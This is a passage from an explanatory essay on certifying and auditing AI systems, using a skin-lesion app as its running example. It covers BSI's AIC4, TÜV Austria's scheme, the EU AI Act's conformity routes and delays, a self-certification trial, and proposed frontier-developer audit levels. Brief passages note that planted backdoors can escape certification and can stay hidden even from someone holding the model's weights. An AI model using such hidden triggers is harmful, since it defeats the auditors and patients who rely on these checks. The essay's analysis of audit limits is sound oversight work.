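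BSI calls it an open question how far anyone can audit the robustness or explainability of neural networks. AIC4 therefore requires the provider to analyse what a lack of robustness could cause, take measures, and disclose in the report the kind and limits of the service's robustness. For explainability, the provider decides whether its customers need explanations and documents what it did in response. An AIC4 audit doesn't establish whether the provider handles personal data lawfully, and it covers bias only where it affects information security.

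The customer then has to judge whether the service is good enough. BSI warns that a report doesn't mean a service is robust or accurate enough for a given use, and that the customer bears any remaining risk. BSI doesn't choose the auditors and never sees their reports. It is open about this division of labour, but the arrangement only works for readers with expertise. A hospital's security department could ask why the provider tested with such a weak attack, but a patient couldn't and would probably assume that having a report means the service passed.

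BSI has also decided not to update AIC4 while international work on test criteria continues. It wrote the catalogue with boosted decision trees, random forests and deep neural networks in mind, and says that other methods, such as reinforcement learning, would need adapted or additional criteria.

### TÜV Austria and the real skin-lesion app

The closest thing to a certificate for the invented lesion app comes from TÜV Austria. At BSI's 2021 workshop, the company presented its catalogue with a real example, the "Skin Lesion App", which detects skin cancer on a phone and belongs to a telemedicine platform for dermatology. According to Berghoff and colleagues' summary of the talk, the auditors found problems with data bias and privacy that were relevant to both the functional and the ethical parts of the catalogue, but the company concluded that the developers had consistently applied "ethics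 by design". The summary doesn't include a miss rate, so readers can't tell how well the app recognised melanomas.

At that time the catalogue covered only low-risk applications of supervised learning (training on labelled examples). An app for detecting skin cancer is low-risk only if something else limits the harm, such as a dermatologist who checks its answers. The restriction to low risk seems to have been dropped by October 2023, because TÜV Austria promised tests and certification for safety-critical applications in the title of its presentation *Trusted AI* (2023). According to the company's web page on the scheme, it still covers only supervised learning, which would include the lesion network but not the language model that explains its results.

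TÜV Austria describes a procedure that begins with documents and interviews, followed by a technical inspection of the model and its protection against manipulation. The company then issues the certificate, conducts a monitoring audit every year, and recertifies the system after three years. Its web page lists 56 test categories: 21 on secure software development, 14 on data protection, 9 on ethics, and 12 on the data, the model and its documentation.

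The statistical test of performance on a fresh random sample is the strongest part, because it yields a claim about the model itself. For robustness, Schweighofer and colleagues explain that the developer has to define the kinds of unusual input that might occur, collect samples of each and show that the system detects them. The lesion app's maker might supply photographs of tattoos, insect bites and carpets, and the result would hold only for those kinds of picture.

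The developer has to identify possible routes of attack, choose a meaningful measure for the size of a change, consider defences and test the model with current attack methods. Schweighofer and colleagues leave poisoned data, attacks on privacy and deliberate misuse to future work. A certificate would therefore give no assurance against a backdoor like the one an employee could plant with a blue dot. They also refer developers of systems with relevant risks to a separate security certificate, such as one under ISO/IEC 27001.

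The company claims more for the certificate in its marketing than in its research. According to the web page, the certificate "confirms the robustness, safety and suitability" of an application for defined uses. Schweighofer and colleagues, several of whom work for the company, describe it as a statement that a system meets the requirements of their catalogue. They add that the method belongs to no accredited scheme and doesn't replace assessment by a notified body under the AI Act. Buyers should rely on the researchers' narrower description.

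Official certificates for skin-cancer apps are also easy to misread. The Graz company medaia obtained EU approval for its app SkinScreener as a class IIa medical device, and a notified body certified the company's quality management under ISO 13485, according to OTS's *IIa EU-Medizinprodukte- und ISO 13485-Zertifizierungen für App zur Hautkrebs-Früherkennung* (2022). The Dutch app SkinVision reached the same class in 2025. Class IIa is the second lowest of the four EU classes (I, IIa, IIb and III), though IO+'s *Highest European certification for skin cancer detection app* (2025) presents it as a top grade. The classes rank how much harm a device could do, not how well it works. Software that informs a diagnosis starts in class IIa and moves up if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death, so the class depends heavily on the role the maker claims for the app.

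### The AI Act's requirements

The EU's AI Act is a legal counterpart to these voluntary schemes. Articles 9 to 15 contain its requirements for high-risk systems, and the table applies them to the lesion app.

| Article | Subject | A question for the lesion app | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Risk management | Did the maker set limits before testing? | Records |
| 10 | Data governance | Do the photographs cover dark skin? | Records and samples of data |
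| 11 | Technical documentation | Can an authority follow the design decisions? | Records |
| 12 | Record-keeping | Does the log contain the version and the output? | Records and a trial run |
| 13 | Transparency | Do the instructions state the miss rate, and for whom? | Documents |
| 14 | Human oversight | Can a doctor understand and overrule the answer? | Documents and trials with users |
| 15 | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | How many melanomas does the app miss, and can an attacker hide one? | Tests |

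Only Article 15 depends mainly on how the trained network behaves. It requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity but gives no numerical limits, so somebody has to set them for each use.

In *Assessing High-Risk Systems*, Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025) tried to turn the Act into a list of checks. They separate controls, which examine documents and safeguards, from tests, which examine behaviour. They also record whether each check concerns the data, the model, the process or the finished product. They list seven methods for robustness and safety, five of which are tests. Only one targets the model, by checking whether the network's confidence matches its accuracy. Under "stress testing", the assessor asks whether the developer has exposed the system to extreme conditions, and under "red teaming", whether the developer tries to attack it. An assessor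 could answer yes to both questions after reading two reports, even if the system had failed every test in them.

Buscemi and colleagues present the list as a starting point. It shows how an audit of robustness can turn into an audit of procedure, because checking whether somebody ran a test is much easier than deciding which result is good enough. An assessor can avoid this by asking what limit the result must meet before asking for the result.

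### Who carries out the assessment

Article 43 of the Act sets out three routes to conformity. Makers of most stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, assess their own compliance and don't need outside approval. They check their quality management and technical documentation against the Act and sign a declaration of conformity.

The rule is stricter for biometric systems, which include emotion recognition. The maker may do its own assessment only if it has fully applied harmonised standards or, where they exist, common specifications from the European Commission. Otherwise, a notified body must examine the quality management system and the technical documentation.

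AI in a product that already has its own safety law follows that law's procedure. The lesion app, for example, is a medical device of class IIa or above, so it needs a notified body, and this also makes it a high-risk system under the AI Act. The notified body must then check the Act's requirements along with the medical ones. Buscemi and colleagues report that EU states were still designating notified bodies for the Act in December 2025.

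Harmonised standards are European standards written at the Commission's request. Once the Commission has listed one in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a system built to it meets the corresponding legal requirement. Without such a standard, a maker has to argue from the wording of the Act that its system complies, and an assessor has no agreed criteria for rejecting that argument.

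The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC assigned this work to a joint committee, JTC 21, which covers accuracy and robustness in a separate draft, prEN 18229-2. The committee missed its original 2025 deadline, and Autischer and colleagues found in January 2026 that the set of standards was still incomplete. Even the complete set may not specify how robust a system must be. The existing international standards on the robustness of neural networks describe methods but set no limit, and a European standard covering job software, lifts and skin-cancer apps can hardly set one limit for all of them.

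The delay has led to a change in the law. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, was published on 24 July 2026 and entered into force three days later. According to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, the high-risk rules were postponed so that technical standards and national authorities would be in place before enforcement begins. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* states that the requirements now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, for example in employment, education and biometrics, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. National Law Review lists medical devices among these products, so the lesion app's maker has until the later date.

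Systems on the market before the deadline have to comply only once their design changes significantly. This gives makers a reason to sell early and to describe later changes as minor. The Commission also has to publish guidelines on applying the Act's rules on risk management and quality management (FPF, *EU AI Act Timeline*, 2026), though auditors need the least help in those areas.

### A trial of self-certification

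Autischer and colleagues tested what a developer can learn by certifying its own system. They chose a network that recognises emotions in faces for RIOT, an art installation in which a film changes with the viewer's expression, captured by a webcam. They used an assessment catalogue from Fraunhofer, a long questionnaire on six dimensions of trustworthiness, but had time to examine only reliability and fairness.

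The researchers rebuilt the installation's original network, which had about 1,700 parameters and sorted faces into anger, fear, calm and surprise. It classified 53.88% of the validation pictures correctly. The documents gave such accuracy figures but not the network's confidence in its answers. When the researchers ran the network, its average confidence was about 27%, barely above the 25% that an even spread over the four emotions would give. The entropy of its output was 1.38, close to the maximum of ln 4, or 1.386, which an even spread would produce.

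They concluded that the network was unreliable, and that an assessor who reads only documents can miss such a fault. The second conclusion is right, but the low confidence is weaker evidence than they suggest. A network first gives each emotion a score s, and the usual formula turns the scores into probabilities:

p₁ = e^(s₁) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + e^(s₃) + e^(s₄))

Suppose the scores are 0.2 for anger and 0.1 for each of the others. The confidence in "anger" is then 27%. If a programmer multiplied all the scores by 24, that confidence would rise to 79%, and no answer would change. The original network's training method rewarded the right proportions between the scores regardless of their size, so its low confidence may have been largely due to the scale of the scores.

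The researchers then built a larger network with more than 300,000 parameters, added a third collection of pictures and labelled the faces by gender, race and age. Its accuracy on the test pictures was 68.19%, above the required minimum of 60%. Its average confidence rose to 78.7%, which they count as an improvement in reliability. But its confidence exceeded its accuracy by about ten points, so the network was overconfident. An auditor should compare the two figures, because high confidence alone does not show that a network is reliable.

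On fairness, the network was right for nearly 70% of white faces, 67% of Asian faces and 62% of African-American faces. The largest gap was 7.85 points, which the researchers accepted. For people over 70, accuracy was 45.61%, far below the minimum for the system as a whole. The researchers had found no more pictures of old people and argued that the installation wasn't mainly meant for them, and the network passed on both dimensions.

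An outside auditor could have reached the same result, but only after restricting the certificate to viewers under 70. In this case, the people who built the network also judged which gaps were acceptable and excused the group with the worst result. Autischer and colleagues acknowledge that certifying one's own system differs from an independent assessment, and that other uses would require a solution for older people.

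The trial did improve the system. The original data had no information on age or race, so nobody could have checked fairness until the developers obtained it to answer the questionnaire. They also found that answering the questions during development produced most of the documentation. As a legal assessment, however, the trial would have failed at the first step. Emotion recognition counts as biometrics, so without harmonised standards or common specifications, the system's maker may not do its own assessment and must go to a notified body.

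### Audits of frontier developers

The AI Act's high-risk rules are based on a system's intended purpose. The most capable general-purpose models have no single purpose, and some of their risks arise inside the company developing them, before anyone sells them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes auditing the whole developer. Auditors would examine models, computers, information security and how managers make safety decisions, including for models that only employees use.

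Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit can justify. Level 1 matches the best audits that exist today, in which auditors have limited time, focus on a particular system and rely heavily on what the company tells them. At level 2, auditors see more internal information, rely less on the company's word and assess risks across the organisation. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a baseline for all frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones.

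Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible, either technically or organisationally. At level 4, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company. They could hardly do this by inspecting a finished model, because some backdoors provably remain hidden even from someone who has all the weights. They would have to observe the training or obtain records that the company could not have forged.

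The levels cover both procedures and model properties, but they grade the quality of the evidence, not the safety of the model. An audit at level 2 could find that a developer is careless, so a company that advertised "level 2 assurance" without the findings would be telling customers only how thorough the audit was. Brundage and colleagues want reports to include the scope, the level, the conclusions and the reasons for them. Several of the contributors work for organisations that test models for developers, such as METR and Apollo Research, and would gain business from such audits. The proposal does address conflicts of interest in auditing, with rules on disclosing financial ties, waiting periods for staff who move between auditors and the companies they audit, and a search for ways to pay auditors other than by the company they audit.

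Illinois's SB 315 deals with outside audits of frontier developers' safety procedures. The 2025 text of California's AB 1405 requires auditors to register with a state agency and gives people a way to report misconduct by a registered auditor. Like ISO/IEC 42006, such a rule may lead to better auditors, but it doesn't define what a model has to achieve.

The only federal measure is a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026 (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). It provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of the company's board. All three are organisational arrangements. An auditor could confirm that the committee exists and meets, and the company could still release a model with undetected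 dangerous behaviour.

### What a useful attestation should contain

An auditor of the lesion app could avoid most misreadings by stating precisely what was examined. For a version with the threshold at 0.3, a sound attestation might contain the following points:

- It applies to version 4.0, with the hash of the weights file, on three named phone models with the flash on.
- It covers adults in the EU who photograph a mole at home, and excludes moles under tattoos.
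- On a new random sample, the app missed 60 of 2,000 melanomas, so the auditor is 95% confident that the miss rate is below 4%.
- The sample contained too few melanomas on dark skin to support a separate limit for these patients.
- The auditor didn't test the app against deliberate attacks or search the network for backdoors.
- The attestation lapses if the maker changes the network, the threshold or the supported phones.

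Makers would most like to leave out the fourth and fifth points, but without them, a reader will assume that an expert who certified a medical app looked into those matters.

Financial auditors who can't obtain enough evidence to judge a company's accounts issue a disclaimer of opinion, which means they decline to say whether the accounts are right. AI auditors need the same option. If the lesion app's maker kept no patient ID numbers, nobody can check whether the same patients appear in both the training and test photographs, so the auditor should decline to confirm the miss rate. The auditor should also refuse to certify that the app resists attacks in general, because no available method could support that claim.

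The last point on the list matters because software is updated more often than certificates are. According to Schweighofer and colleagues, a developer who changes a certified model without authorisation will generally lose the certificate. An app with monthly updates goes through 12 versions between two yearly audits. If each update includes a retrained network, the auditors examined at most one of the 12 networks.

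The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medical devices, lets a maker submit a predetermined change control plan with a device. In its final guidance of December 2024, the FDA asks that the plan include a description of the planned changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can carry out these changes without a new application, but any other significant change still needs one.

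The lesion app's plan could allow the maker to retrain the network every six months on new photographs from the same three phone models. Before each release, the maker would test the new network on 2,000 newly collected melanomas and keep the old version if the new one failed. Extending the app to children's moles would fall outside the plan. The scheme suits classical auditors, who can check afterwards whether the maker followed its protocol, but it is expensive because the maker would need 4,000 new biopsied melanomas a year. The plan must also correct for repeated testing, for example with the fallback procedure.

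The AI Act has a similar rule for systems that continue to learn in use. Changes that the maker planned and documented at the first assessment don't count as a substantial modification, so they don't require a new assessment.

AI systems in use also need monitoring between tests. TS 104008, a specification from the European standards body ETSI, describes how to do this automatically. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Continuous auditing of AI systems in accordance with the EU AI Act* explains that the method translates legal requirements into measurable criteria and collects evidence throughout the system's life. The results can support a self-assessment, an outside assessment or a certificate. Brundage and colleagues likewise want audit findings to expire automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. They would combine automatic monitoring with periodic deep assessments and reviews after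 major changes.

For the lesion app, a program could check every day whether the phones run the approved file and what share of photographs the app calls malignant. With 20% false alarms and a 3% miss rate, that share should be about 20.4%. If it rose to 25% after a phone maker changed its camera software, the program would flag the jump. But if the miss rate rose from 3% to 10%, the app would miss more than three times as many melanomas and the daily figures would still look normal, because melanomas are so rare that the share would fall by only 0.035 percentage points. Continuous auditing works well for what a computer can measure without a diagnosis, but the app's maker still has to follow up patients to learn the rest.

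### Should anyone certify processes already?

There is a good case for certifying procedures now, without waiting for methods to audit robustness. The Dutch auditors found that ordinary failings such as weak access control are common. Requiring a company to keep versions, data and test results in order also prepares it to use better tests when they arrive, because it can't reconstruct records it never kept. The emotion-recognition trial shows a third benefit: the developers found gaps in their data because a catalogue included questions about them.

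Few buyers ask whether a certificate covers the organisation or the product. Between 1997 and 2010, the inspection company TÜV Rheinland acted as notified body for the French firm Poly Implant Prothèse and certified its quality management. The firm filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone and hid this from its auditors. Hundreds of thousands of women received its implants, which carried the European conformity mark. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits or test devices, but had to act if it saw signs that they might not meet the requirements.

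Those implants involved fraud, but a neural network made under a valid certificate can fail without it. The maker may honestly follow a certified procedure, file every record and still release an app that misses melanomas photographed under a bedroom lamp. The certificate would be correct because it covers only the procedure, but patients who took it as proof that the app works would be worse off than if they had never seen it.

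This objection is strong against process certificates used alone, but much weaker if they are only the first condition for approval. A hospital could require ISO/IEC 42001 certification from every supplier and still refuse to buy without a recent test on an independent sample. Regulators drew a similar lesson from the implants. The EU's 2017 medical device regulation requires notified bodies to visit makers unannounced at least once every five years and to test samples of the makers' products. A notified body could download the lesion app to an ordinary phone, compare the network's hash with that of the approved one, and run the app on photographs that the maker has never seen.
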